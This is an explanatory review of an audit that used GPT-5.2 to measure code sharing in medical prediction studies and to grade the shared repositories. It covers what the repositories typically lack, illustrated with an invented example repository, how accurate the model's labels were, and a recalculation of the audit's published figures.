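Computer scientists publish code much more often. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) collected 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the 52,328 that reported experiments rather than only theory, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The audit's rate for medical prediction studies in 2024 was 14.5%, slightly above the rate for AI research a decade earlier.

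Like the audit, Coakley and colleagues used an LLM, in their case Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it the text of each paper and asked whether the paper shared its code, with a supporting quotation. They compared the answers with their own reading of 160 randomly chosen papers and found close agreement on code. But a paper needed only to mention a link to get a "yes". The labels on an older set of 400 hand-labelled papers, which they used to refine their instructions, had originally included whether each link still worked, but they dropped that condition because the LLM could not test links. Their 69% is therefore most comparable to the audit's loosest count, which was 522 papers, or 13.2% over all years.

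A stricter count of AI papers produced a lower figure. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined papers published between 2021 and 2025 at five conferences, three of which Coakley and colleagues also covered. They used a largely automated check of the repositories and found public code for between 40% and 50% of papers, depending on the conference. Some repositories contain only a note that the code is coming soon, more than a year after publication. A paper that links to one of these would pass Coakley and colleagues' test but fail this one. Such repositories are unlikely to account for the whole gap, because Hicsonmez and colleagues also kept theoretical papers in the total and included two computer vision conferences that the other study left out.

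The two studies also differ on the direction of the trend. Coakley and colleagues, whose figures end in 2024, found that sharing was still increasing overall, although it had levelled off at one conference, ICLR. Hicsonmez and colleagues found a marked fall in 2025 at all five of their conferences, with the decline beginning in 2023 at ICLR and the vision conference CVPR. A shift towards pure theory cannot explain the decline, because the proportion of papers on topics that call for experiments rose over the same years.

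Most AI researchers can also publish their data or use public data. In 2024, 91% of the experimental papers in the study by Coakley and colleagues used open datasets. In healthcare AI, Wu and colleagues estimate that 65% to 75% of papers relied on private data, although their check of 30 papers suggests that this is too high. Code is less useful to other researchers when they cannot run it on the same patients' data, so a hospital team with confidential records may see less reason to prepare it for publication.

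## What the shared repositories contained

The team's software downloaded the 380 repositories that had code and turned each one into a single text file for GPT-5.2 to read. It copied program files and READMEs (the introductory notes at the top of a repository) in full and left out large binary files, such as datasets, saved models and compiled programs. It shortened any other file longer than 3,000 tokens (word fragments that an LLM processes), or roughly 2,000 English words, to that length. Otherwise, one long table could have exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text an LLM can take in at once.

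The software took each repository's default branch, the version a visitor sees first, as it stood on the day of the analysis. GPT-5.2 therefore graded the new version if the authors had rewritten their code since publication, and it did not assess code in other branches, even if one of them held the version behind the paper.

The TRIPOD-Code committee chose 14 yes-or-no questions to ask about each repository. A simple program could have answered some of them, for example by looking for a file named "LICENSE", but checking whether a README explains what the programs produce requires reading it. Pollard says in Deborah's article that LLMs helped with information "scattered across papers and software repositories". GPT-5.2 also listed each repository's programming languages and commented briefly on its strengths and weaknesses.

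The instructions mistakenly tell GPT-5.2 to leave the question about package versions blank if the answer to that same question is no. The answer template has the rule the team must have intended, which is to leave it blank if the repository lists no packages. The mistake should not have changed the published figure, because that figure is a share of all 380 repositories and a blank counts the same as a "no".

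### The delirium repository and the audit's results

The invented study of delirium after hip surgery linked to a repository named "hip-delirium". Suppose that the repository is public and contains two files. The README reads "Code for our paper on delirium after hip surgery. Needs pandas and scikit-learn." (Pandas is a Python library for handling tables.) The other file, in the "scripts" folder, is a Python program with these main lines:

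```python
predictors = ["age", "cog", "asa", "hb", "alb", "frail2"]
data = pd.read_excel("C:/Users/marta/Desktop/hip_final3.xlsx")
train, test = train_test_split(data, test_size=0.3)
model = LogisticRegression(penalty="none")
model.fit(train[predictors], train["delirium"])
test["risk"] = model.predict_proba(test[predictors])[:, 1]
test.to_csv("outputs/risks.csv")
```

The program opens a spreadsheet of patients, sets aside a random 30% for testing, fits a logistic regression to the rest and saves each test patient's predicted risk.

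The table shows how many of the 380 repositories had each feature, according to Sounack and colleagues, and the answer "hip-delirium" would probably get. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "yes" more often than it wrongly answered "no", so several of the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

| Purpose | Feature | Repositories with it | "hip-delirium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the code | README | 80.5% | Yes |
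| | README that states purpose and outputs | 52.1% | No |
| | Modular code | 42.4% | No |
| Running it | List of dependencies | 37.6% | Yes |
| | Versions of dependencies | 21.6% | No |
| | Hardware requirements | 8.4% | No |
| | Data or a sample | 37.1% | No |
| Getting the same numbers | Fixed random seed | 64.3% of the 286 with random steps | No |
| | Tests | 3.9% | No |
| Using and citing it | Licence | 35.3% | No |
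| | Link to the paper | 36.8% | No |
| | Citation | 19.5% | No |

The two remaining questions asked whether the repository was empty and whether comments in the code explained it well enough.

### Understanding the code

Going by the percentages, 306 repositories had a README, and 198 of these explained the code's purpose and expected output. The other 108, about a third, left out at least one of these. The README of "hip-delirium", for example, names the paper's subject but does not describe the output. A newcomer has to read the program to find out that it saves a table of risks, and even then will not learn which of the paper's results the table supports.

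Predictor names are another obstacle. A doctor could guess that "hb" stands for haemoglobin and "alb" for albumin, but "frail2" could be a second frailty score, a revised one or a score reduced to two categories. Authors can solve this with a data dictionary, which explains every variable. Streiber, Hoepel and colleagues (2025) recommend one in *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research*. They had looked through the internal code archive of the Rotterdam Study, which has followed ageing residents since 1990, and found that researchers had often written code only for themselves, without comments or headings.

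*Code Sharing in Healthcare Research*, a practical guide by Hughes-Noehrer, Parkes and colleagues (2025), shows how much comments can help by printing the same few lines of R in three forms. The code relates smoking to weight change between 1971 and 1982. The first form has no comments, and its lines run together without spaces. The second has blank lines between steps and a comment explaining that the analysis ignores people whose 1982 weight is missing. The third has a comment for every step and lists the versions of R and its packages at the end.

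Even the third form contains a mistake in a comment, which describes the predictor "qsmk" as the quantity smoked. In this public survey dataset, "qsmk" records whether a person quit smoking. The code would still run correctly, but someone who trusted the comment would misread the result.

Modular code is divided into functions, named blocks that each do one job, rather than written as one or a few long scripts. With a function for cleaning patient records, a team can apply the same cleaning to the training patients, the test patients and patients from another hospital. Without one, programmers tend to copy and paste the code. If it has a mistake, they must then correct every copy, and may miss one. For *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) looked for copied code in 1,510 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024. In 42% of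 these notebooks, which combine code with text and results, they found a passage of at least ten lines that occurred three or more times.

### Running it

Suppose a doctoral student at a Swedish hospital downloads "hip-delirium" to try the method on local patients. The student installs pandas and scikit-learn and runs the program, but it fails at the line that opens the spreadsheet because the file path points to another user's desktop.

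When Sounack and colleagues looked through repositories themselves, they found hard-coded paths like this one and code that depended on loosely referenced outside tools. A hard-coded path is quick to fix if the authors point it out. In the sample of notebooks that Kashiwa and colleagues tried to run, one needed a single path changed, and it worked because the documentation explained where and how to change it.

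The student still has no spreadsheet for the file path to point to. The Portuguese patients' records are confidential, and nothing in the repository shows how to arrange other patients' data. The program includes the column names but not the units, which a few sample rows would have made clear. If the Portuguese team recorded haemoglobin in grams per decilitre, typical values would be around 12, whereas a Swedish hospital that uses grams per litre would enter 120. The program would run on either scale, but the Swedish coefficient for haemoglobin would be about a tenth of the published size even if the effect were identical.

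The next problem is that pandas needs another package, openpyxl, to open this kind of spreadsheet, and neither the README nor the program mentions it. Other repositories omit more. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) built software that works out missing packages from the lines in which a program loads them. Of the 116 repositories they examined from biomedical papers, 37 (32%) had a "requirements.txt" file, the usual place to list the packages a Python program needs. The audit's rate was similar, at 37.6%, though it also accepted other files and lists in a README. Their software can recover the names of packages but not the versions, and it would not have found openpyxl, because the program never loads it by name.

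The next failure occurs because the repository doesn't list software versions. The Portuguese team wrote the program with version 1.1 of scikit-learn, which accepted the setting `penalty="none"` for an ordinary logistic regression. Versions from 1.4 onwards reject it and require a slightly different spelling. If the student deletes the setting, the program runs, but scikit-learn applies its default penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The program then gives different predicted risks from those in the paper without showing an error message.

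Listing versions for the three packages might not be enough, because packages depend on other packages. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) studied programs written by AI agents and traced the packages they loaded by recording each run. One machine learning project declared three packages, needed a fourth, and loaded 52 when it ran. Pandas and scikit-learn both rely on NumPy, a library for numerical work, and older releases of pandas fail with NumPy 2. The safest list therefore contains every package installed on the authors' computer. One command prints this list in Python, and in R the command `sessionInfo()` prints the packages in use with their versions.

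Experienced programmers struggle with these problems too. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), researchers tried to run the code behind software engineering papers. In one case, they spent nearly ten hours resolving dependencies between packages, a problem they concluded proper versioning could have avoided.

The program now fits its model but fails on the last line, because it tries to save the results in a folder named "outputs" that does not exist. The folder was empty when Marta uploaded the project, and Git, the system behind GitHub, does not store empty folders. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports the same fault in one real replication package and a missing line to load a library in another.

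Any laptop can fit a regression with six predictors, so leaving out the hardware requirements does no harm. For a neural network trained on thousands of scans, a reader would need to know how much memory the job takes and whether it requires a graphics processor. GPT-5.2 could skip the question about seeds when a program had no random steps, but it had to answer "no" for every repository that listed no hardware, even when the analysis was small. The audit's figure of 8.4% for hardware requirements therefore doesn't show how many repositories left out something a reader needed.

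### Getting the same numbers

Even with the original patients' data, the student would get different results on every run, because the program splits the patients at random without a fixed seed and so tests the model on a different group each time. If the Portuguese study had 300 patients and one in five developed delirium, the test group would contain 90 patients, about 18 of them with delirium. In a group of that size, the standard error for a model with a true AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.07, so one run could easily give 0.70 and another 0.80. Adding `random_state=1` to the line that splits the patients would make the split repeatable.

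About 102 of the 286 repositories with random steps did not set a seed. Seeds were still one of the most common features in the audit, probably because setting one takes only a few characters and many programming tutorials include it. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues warn that even with a fixed seed, the software version, the operating system and the method of generating random numbers can each cause small differences. Fixing a seed without listing versions therefore solves only part of the problem. A seed also makes a result repeatable even if it came from a lucky division of the data.

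Tests are short programs that check whether other code works correctly. Only about 15 of the 380 repositories had any, even though the team counted single lines that check the inputs. For "hip-delirium", one such line could stop the program if any haemoglobin value was below 3 or above 25. This would have shown the student the difference in units immediately.

### Permission and credit

Most of the repositories, roughly 246, had no licence. According to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, the usual copyright law then applies, so nobody else may reproduce the code, distribute it or create something new from it. Visitors can view the code and copy it within GitHub, but *No permission*, a page on GitHub's companion site about licences, explains that this does not entitle them to use, modify or share it. The researchers who published this code probably did not intend such a restriction, since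 they had chosen to make it public. The student would have to write to Marta for permission before building on the program.

A link to the paper helps people who find the repository first, perhaps through a search engine, because they can look up what "frail2" means and check whether the model performed well. A citation tells them how to credit the authors. Neither affects whether the program works, and an author can add both in one line when the repository accompanies a single paper.

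### Short repairs

Marta could fix nearly all of this in an afternoon:

- The README says that the program fits the model from the paper and saves one predicted risk per test patient. It also gives the paper's citation and link.
- A short list explains the six predictors and their units.
- A "requirements.txt" file lists every installed package with its version, and the README gives the version of Python.
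- The program looks for the patients in a folder named "data" inside the repository, and creates the "outputs" folder if it is missing.
- The random division has a seed, and one line checks the haemoglobin values.
- The repository has a standard licence and a small file of invented patients.

"hip-delirium" would then have ten of the twelve features in the table, lacking only modular code and hardware requirements, which a program this short doesn't need.

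### Invented patients and other good practices

Sounack and colleagues also found many examples of good practice, including the use of sample or synthetic datasets where the authors could not share the originals. The first rows for "hip-delirium" might look like this:

| age | cog | asa | hb | alb | frail2 | delirium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 22 | 3 | 11.2 | 34 | 5 | 1 |
| 71 | 29 | 2 | 13.5 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
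| 90 | 18 | 3 | 10.4 | 31 | 6 | 1 |

These patients are made up, but the rows show the order of the columns, the scale of each measurement and the use of 1 for delirium. Marta could generate a few hundred such rows by drawing random values from plausible ranges. The student could then run the whole program and see its output before preparing any real records.

The results would be meaningless, since random values contain no real relationship between albumin and delirium. A team can make synthetic data more realistic by imitating the patterns in its patients' records, but it must then make sure that no synthetic patient resembles a real one too closely. Simple invented rows avoid that risk and are enough to show how a program works.

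The audit's figure for data, 37.1%, counts both repositories that included the original dataset and those that had only a sample. Readers could try to reproduce the published results only with the original dataset. For teams that share neither the dataset nor a sample, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues suggest publishing code that generates synthetic data, or explaining why the data are unavailable and how others might get access. Streiber and colleagues add that even variable types and labels are useful to researchers who have access to the same dataset, such as UK Biobank, a large British health study.

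Some repositories had step-by-step instructions for reproducing the results. Others had functions that specify the type of value they accept, so a programmer can see that haemoglobin should be a number rather than the word "low". The team also praised authors who had archived their code permanently. On GitHub, which hosted most of the repositories, owners can delete their work at any time. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* advises authors to pair GitHub with an archive such as Zenodo, where each deposit gets a permanent identifier. The audit team did this with its own code. Only 3.4% of the linked repositories were on Zenodo, though some of the GitHub repositories may have had an archived copy that the paper did not mention.

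### Journals and programming languages

Sounack and colleagues compared the features across journals with more than five graded repositories. No journal was consistently best or worst. *PLOS Digital Health* had the highest average, 11.9% above the average for all repositories. But the audit included at most ten of its repositories, so one repository could shift its rate on any feature by ten percentage points or more.

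The lowest-ranking journal scored zero on seven features. Small samples produce some zeros by chance, particularly for rare features such as tests. A journal with six repositories of average quality would score zero on about two of the twelve features in the table by chance (computed here). Seven is well above that, but it is less surprising given that this journal was the worst of many and that an author who neglects one feature probably neglects others. The team also found that journals where more authors shared code did not necessarily have better repositories.

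Python appeared in 190 repositories and R, a language designed for statistics, in 189. Python's share grew steadily, overtaking R's in 2023 and reaching more than half of all languages recorded by 2025. The most likely reason is the spread of machine learning, which is usually done in Python. In the *Nature* papers that Kashiwa and colleagues examined, which cover all the sciences, Python was already clearly ahead in 2024, appearing in 274 of 518 repositories compared with 206 for R.

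The spread of Python could raise the share of repositories with a list of dependencies, even if researchers take no more care than before. The audit counted dependencies only if they appeared in a separate file or the README, and its three examples of such files are all typical of Python projects. Many R users load their packages at the top of a script, where a reader can find the names, and have no separate list.

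Only 13 repositories contained SQL, the language for extracting records from databases. Hospitals keep most of their records in databases, and the code that extracts them is where to check for label leakage. Some teams may have embedded their SQL in Python or R programs, where GPT-5.2 might not have listed it separately. Others may have received their data as ready-made files, in which case the patients were selected outside the shared code.

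### How much each feature matters

Sounack and colleagues ranked journals by an average that gives every feature the same weight. A repository with a README, a clear statement of purpose, a licence, a link and a citation could score five points, the same as one with a README, a list of packages, their versions, sample data and a fixed seed. A newcomer would have a good chance of running the code in the second repository but might never get the first to start.

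The right standard also depends on the kind of software. *Three-Tier Model of Research Software*, a page from the toolkit of the European software quality project EVERSE, divides research software into analysis code (typically small scripts for the author's own use), tools that other projects adopt, and infrastructure such as NumPy. Most code for prediction studies is analysis code. EVERSE's list of quality measures, *All indicators*, calls for software tests in tools and infrastructure but not in analysis code, for which it rates documentation and citation as "good to have". By this standard, the very low rate of tests in the audit is not a serious concern, although the influence prediction models can have on treatment is a reason to ask for at least a few input checks.

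EVERSE rates a licence as crucial for analysis code but dependency management only as recommended. For someone who wants to check a paper, these ratings should be reversed. They can still read unlicensed code and ask the authors for permission, but a missing package stops the program, and a wrong version can change the results unnoticed. When Samuel and colleagues ran notebooks from biomedical papers, the two most common errors were missing modules and missing files. A licence becomes essential when a hospital or company wants to build on the code.

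Versions and data are the two features hardest for a newcomer to supply, and the published percentages do not show how many repositories had both. The most it could be is 82 (2.1% of the 3,967 studies), because only 82 had versions. If the two features were unrelated, about 30 repositories would have both. The real number is probably between the two, because authors who are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. The team has published its data, so anyone could count them.

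The guide by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues, including Gary Collins of the audit team, covers most of the same features. It also covers whether the code contains every step of data preparation, cleaning and analysis, which none of the audit's 14 questions does. In "hip-delirium", the program starts from a spreadsheet called "hip_final3.xlsx", so somebody had already chosen the patients, calculated "frail2" and dealt with any missing albumin results, perhaps by hand in Excel. The paper promised "the code for data preparation and modelling", but the repository has only the modelling code. Even after Marta's repairs, a reader could not find out how patients with no albumin result were handled.

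## How accurate the language model's readings were

The audit's percentages depend on how accurately GPT-5.2 read the papers and repositories. To test this, Thomas Sounack and Raffaele Giancotti labelled 500 randomly selected papers by hand for scope and shared code, then graded the repositories they had found. GPT-5.2's labels for the papers matched theirs almost completely, but its grades for the repositories matched less closely, and a few of the published percentages may be off by more than ten points.

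### The check of 500 papers

Sounack and colleagues measured agreement with precision, recall and the F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. A model that answers "yes" every time has perfect recall but may have terrible precision, so F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

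The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high.

The annotators judged 395 of the 500 papers to be in scope and 105 to be out of scope. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.98 on the in-scope papers and 0.93 on the out-of-scope papers, for an average of 0.97 weighted by number of papers. These scores imply that it wrongly included six papers and wrongly excluded seven or eight (computed here). At that rate, it would have misjudged about 140 of the 5,251 papers it screened. But the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the total of 3,967 is probably close to what the annotators would have reached by hand.

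The annotators also recorded 39 references to shared code, and GPT-5.2 returned the same result for 36 of them (92.3%). It reported shared code in four papers where the annotators had recorded none. The team then rechecked all seven disagreements.

| GPT-5.2's answer | Papers | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A different link | 1 | Both links led to the same Zenodo deposit |
| No link, where the annotators had one | 2 | The annotators had recorded a web application and a public health dataset, neither of which is a code repository |
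| Code in a supplement, where the annotators had nothing | 3 | The papers did state that the supplement contained code |
| A link, where the annotators had nothing | 1 | The repository held saved models rather than analytical code |

Five of the seven cases were therefore human slips, and the Zenodo case was not a real disagreement. Judged by the team's instructions, GPT-5.2 was wrong only in the last case, the hypertension study described earlier.

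The annotators were looking for shared code but recorded only four of the seven papers in the sample that had code in a supplement. A person can easily overlook a short remark in a long article, so a review done entirely by hand might have found less code than the audit did.

After these corrections, 40 papers in the sample shared code. GPT-5.2 identified all of them and wrongly counted one other paper as sharing code. If one in 41 of the 482 papers that the audit counted as sharing code were also misclassified, the overall rate of code sharing would fall from 12.2% to 11.9%.

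This corrected score is slightly biased in GPT-5.2's favor because the team re-examined only the disagreements, which could raise the score but not lower it. Any repository that both GPT-5.2 and the annotators overlooked would have gone undetected. The sample is also small, so even with no misses among 40 papers, GPT-5.2 could be missing up to about 9% of shared code in general.

### Grading 29 repositories

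Four of the 39 references pointed to supplements, which left 35 links for the annotators to follow. Three repositories were inaccessible, two links did not lead to a repository, and one repository was empty, as GPT-5.2 correctly reported. The annotators and GPT-5.2 graded the other 29 repositories on the same features.

The repository F1 scores averaged 0.83. This average is not directly comparable with the 0.97 for scope, which covers both "yes" and "no" answers, because the repository scores cover only "yes" answers.

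| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Licence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular code | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Data or a sample | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| README that states purpose and outputs | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Fixed random seed | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| List of dependencies | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Citation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
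| Sufficient comments in the code | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Link to the paper | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The scores for dependency lists fit only one set of counts, in which GPT-5.2 reported a list in 13 repositories and the annotators agreed about 8 of them. That gives a precision of 0.62 (8 ÷ 13) and a recall of 1.00, since the model missed none of the lists the annotators had found. Every citation it reported was real, but it missed about three in seven.

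Sounack and colleagues attribute the pattern to how concrete each question is. A licence file is either present or absent, but whether a program has "sufficient" comments depends on the reader, and the annotators themselves found such questions hard to answer consistently. The team takes this as a sign that researchers need a clearer definition of adequate documentation.

Concreteness doesn't fully explain the scores. A link to the paper is as concrete as a licence but has the lowest score in the table, while modular code, which is partly a matter of taste, scored 0.92. Whether a feature has a usual place may matter more. READMEs, licences and tests tend to have standard file names, which GPT-5.2 could see in the list of files, but a link to the paper may be one line at the bottom of a README or a comment inside a program.

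Some concrete features are also open to interpretation. The README of the invented "hip-delirium" repository reads only "Needs pandas and scikit-learn." One reader would call that a list of dependencies, and another would object that it is a passing remark and leaves out openpyxl.

The perfect score for tests is weak evidence of accuracy, because only 3.9% of all graded repositories had tests and the sample of 29 probably included just one or two that did.

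### What the errors do to the percentages

Precision and recall can be used to estimate what the annotators would have found if they had graded all 380 repositories. Multiplying the number of "yes" answers by precision removes the wrong ones. Dividing by recall then adds the cases that GPT-5.2 missed:

corrected share = reported share × precision ÷ recall

The formula gives 37.6% × 0.62 ÷ 1.00, or about 23%, for dependencies and 19.5% × 1.00 ÷ 0.57, or about 34%, for citations. The table applies it to every feature whose percentage changes. The corrected figures were calculated for this report and do not appear in the audit.

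| Feature | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random seed (repositories with random steps) | 64.3% | 55% |
| README that states purpose and outputs | 52.1% | 36% |
| List of dependencies | 37.6% | 23% |
| Data or a sample | 37.1% | 26% |
| Link to the paper | 36.8% | 18% |
| Hardware requirements | 8.4% | 4% |
| Modular code | 42.4% | 50% |
| Versions of dependencies | 21.6% | 25% |
| Citation | 19.5% | 34% |

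On balance, the corrected figures support the team's claim that GPT-5.2's errors made the repositories look better than they were. The average across the twelve features falls from 37% to 33%. Six features become rarer and three become more common, while READMEs, licences and tests stay the same. But the claim does not hold for every feature, and the published figure for citations is probably much too low.

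The individual corrections are very rough. Precision for dependencies comes from 13 "yes" answers, and its 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.82. Even if recall is perfect, the corrected share could be anywhere from 13% to 31%. Recall for citations may come from as few as seven repositories, of which GPT-5.2 recognized four. If it had recognized one more, the corrected share would be 27% instead of 34%.

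The table also shows more repositories listing dependency versions (25%) than listing dependencies at all (23%), which is impossible. This seems to be because the team checked versions only in the eight repositories that really had a dependency list, so any versions that GPT-5.2 reported for the five mistaken lists were not counted as errors. Seven of the eight real lists gave versions. If the same proportion of the corrected 23% did, about 20% of repositories would list versions, close to the published 21.6%.

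Precision may not carry over from the sample to the full set, because it depends on how common a feature is. In the sample, 21 repositories had no list of dependencies, and GPT-5.2 wrongly reported one in five of them (24%). The rarer real lists are, the more chances it has to make this mistake, and the larger the share of its "yes" answers that will be wrong. Suppose that it made the mistake at the same rate in all 380 repositories and missed no real lists. If *x* is the true share, then

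*x* + 0.24 × (1 − *x*) = 0.376

and *x* is 18%. This is as reasonable a correction as the simpler one, and it differs by five points.

Both methods assume that the annotators were right. In the check of the papers, most of GPT-5.2's apparent mistakes turned out to be the annotators' mistakes, but Sounack and colleagues do not describe rechecking the repository grades in a similar way. If GPT-5.2 found links to papers that the annotators had missed, the published 36.8% would be closer to the true figure than the corrected 18%.

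The team acknowledges that misclassification could modestly affect its estimates and asks readers to treat them as "indicators of overall trends rather than exact counts". That is fair for the broad trends, which hold with or without the correction. Most repositories have a README, very few have tests, and only a minority list the versions of the software they need. The order of the features in between is less certain. Dependencies are almost twice as common as citations in the published figures but less common than citations in the corrected ones.

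Comparisons between journals need even more caution. In *Detection of Open Science Practices in Major Medical Journals*, Vinatier, Dewi and colleagues tested seven automated tools on 312 articles from ten journals. The tools were more accurate for some journals than for others, probably because journals format their articles differently. The team warns that this can bias rankings. Sounack and colleagues do not report GPT-5.2's accuracy by journal, and their sample of 40 papers with code would be too small to show it.

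### Two authors as the standard

Sounack and Giancotti helped to plan the audit, wrote its software and supplied the labels used to test it. The instructions they gave GPT-5.2 for grading repositories match their own codebook (the written rules for annotators) almost word for word. This is a sensible way to test whether the model applies a rule as they do, but it doesn't test whether the rule is a good one. A researcher from another hospital who wanted to reuse the code might reject comments that both they and GPT-5.2 had accepted.

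GPT-5.2's instructions differ from the codebook in one place. They leave out the explanation that a data sample should give a simple overview of the input format and the type of each field. The model may therefore have accepted data files that the annotators thought unhelpful, which would fit its precision of 0.71 for that feature.

The preprint does not report how often the two annotators agreed before discussing their differences, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.2's score of 0.71 for comments is lower than one annotator would score against the other. It also does not report whether the team revised its instructions after seeing GPT-5.2's results on the test papers. If the team did, the scores would be somewhat too high, because the final wording would suit those papers better than the rest.

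The team says it validated all of the model's outputs, but it published scores only for scope, repository links and repository features. It published none for the first author's country, where the code statement appears or the programming languages. These are mostly easy to identify from a page or a list of files, so large errors seem unlikely.

Other studies confirm that human labels are an imperfect standard. For *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues, 2026), trained students read 303 articles twice, and an expert settled disagreements. The expert then rechecked some of the articles where a language model's answers differed from the human labels. Of the 66 data-sharing labels rechecked, 21 were wrong, often because people had understood the definition differently. The error rate across all the articles was lower, since these were disputed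 cases. *The rise of open data practices among bioscientists* (Deeb, Creasey and colleagues, 2025) examined papers by biologists at the University of Edinburgh. A second person scored 15% of the papers without seeing the first scores, and the two sets of scores matched in 86% to 90% of cases.

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on which papers belong in a review. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people reading full texts often reach about 0.8, according to *Transforming literature screening* (Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5.2 and the annotators reached about 0.92 on whether a paper was in scope (computed here from the published scores). The audit's question was simpler than most, because it did not involve judging treatments, patient groups or outcomes.

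### Keyword searches and other language models

In the 30 healthcare AI papers that Wu and colleagues read themselves, their keyword search for shared code had a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.71. GPT-5.2's F1 score for finding code was 0.90 on its original labels, before the second look (computed here). The comparison is loose because only seven of the 30 papers shared code.

The search still got the right total because equal precision and recall cancel in the formula above. The same researchers' search for well-known public datasets underestimated their use. It reported such a dataset in 10 of the 30 papers, and 9 of those reports were correct, but 15 papers had used one. With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60, the search gave an estimate of 33% when the true rate was 50%.

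A more elaborate program does not necessarily do better. Deeb and colleagues tested ODDPub, which looks for typical phrases about open data and code, on 555 papers they had scored by hand. *Who Funds Open Data Sharing?* reports that ODDPub found only 30% of the open code in that test. If it had no false positives, the true rate of code sharing would be more than three times the rate it reported.

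Language models can also be inaccurate at detecting code sharing. Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues ran three of Meta's Llama models on their own computers, and the F1 scores for code sharing ranged from only 0.32 to 0.41. The models were older and smaller than GPT-5.2, and they also received less of each article. GPT-5.2 received the whole text, while a separate program cut each article into short passages and gave the Llama models only the eight that best matched the question, about 2,000 words at most. If the sentence about code was not in those passages, the models could not have found it.

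The journals in that study also put code statements in awkward places. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* print them in a separate supplementary file, and the PLOS journals print them in a column beside the introduction. Adding the supplements did not help, partly because the software could turn only 56% of the files into readable text. The audit avoided some of these problems by downloading articles from PubMed Central as text. Its instructions also excluded code available on request, which the Llama models had to recognize as a separate category.

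Language models generally do better at choosing papers, but their results depend heavily on the selection criteria. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues gave 18 models the titles and abstracts from three earlier reviews and compared the answers with the original reviewers' decisions. In a review of physiotherapy, the models agreed with the reviewers on an average of 4,294 of 4,501 records. The reviewers had kept only 181 records for the next round, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them more often, on 4,320 records.

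In a small review of the costs of healthcare AI, the models agreed with the human decision on only 27 of 66 records. They had to judge six criteria separately, and one "no" excluded a paper. When the researchers instead trained a simple statistical model to weigh the six answers, agreement rose from 40% to 65%, although for physiotherapy the same change lowered it from 92% to 74%. The audit, by contrast, gave GPT-5.2 the full text and asked for a single decision on scope. GPT-5.2 was right 97% of the time. Accepting every paper would have been right 79% of the time, so the high share of in-scope papers does not alone explain its score.

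More recent work gives results close to the audit's. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews, and the best, Llama 3.1, found 93% to 100% of the eligible studies at the full-text stage. GPT-5.2 found 98%. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used the method on 4,609 studies, slightly more than the audit covered. Still, *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) calls for clearer reporting standards and stronger safeguards before reviewers rely on these models routinely.

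GPT-5.2 has a considerable advantage over a search for "GitHub" in finding code. GitHub hosted about 373 of the linked repositories. A search that found all of those papers would return the other 149 of the 522 papers with code only by chance, because they used another host or a supplement. A longer list of search terms would find more of the missing papers, but also more links to other people's software. GPT-5.2 could use the rest of the sentence to identify whose code was linked.

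The advantage of using a language model is less clear for grading repositories. GPT-5.2 scored perfectly on READMEs, licences and tests, but an ordinary program could often find these easily by file name. Its scores were lower for judging whether a README explains the code's purpose and whether the comments are sufficient, the tasks where a program that reads text is most needed. A sensible approach would be to use an ordinary program to check file names and have people check a larger sample of the remaining answers.

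Unlike a keyword search, a language model may also give different answers when run twice on the same paper. Sounack and colleagues do not report testing how often this happened with GPT-5.2. But they name the exact version, dated 11 December 2025, and have published the data from every step of the analysis, so readers can check any answer against the paper or repository even if OpenAI withdraws the model.

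## Whether shared code runs and reproduces the results

As the April preprint describes the audit, nobody ran the shared code, and reading a repository's files, however accurately, cannot show whether the code works. Code can fail because of a missing file even if the repository has a README, a list of versions and a fixed seed, and an undocumented script may run the first time. Dana-Farber's phrase "rarely reproducible" on OncLive therefore went beyond what the team had measured.

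In the preprint, Sounack and colleagues make a similar but smaller inference. They infer from missing features, such as documentation and dependency lists, that availability "does not consistently translate into reproducibility". They also call availability "necessary but insufficient" for computational reproducibility. It is certainly insufficient, and it is necessary by definition if reproducing a result means rerunning the original code. But in 2026 several teams used AI to recover published results without that code.

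### Earlier tests of shared code

The preprint cites two older figures as evidence that published code is often inadequate. Only 5.3% of notebooks from biomedical papers ran successfully, and only 22% of papers at a medical imaging conference had a "repeatable" repository. Both figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

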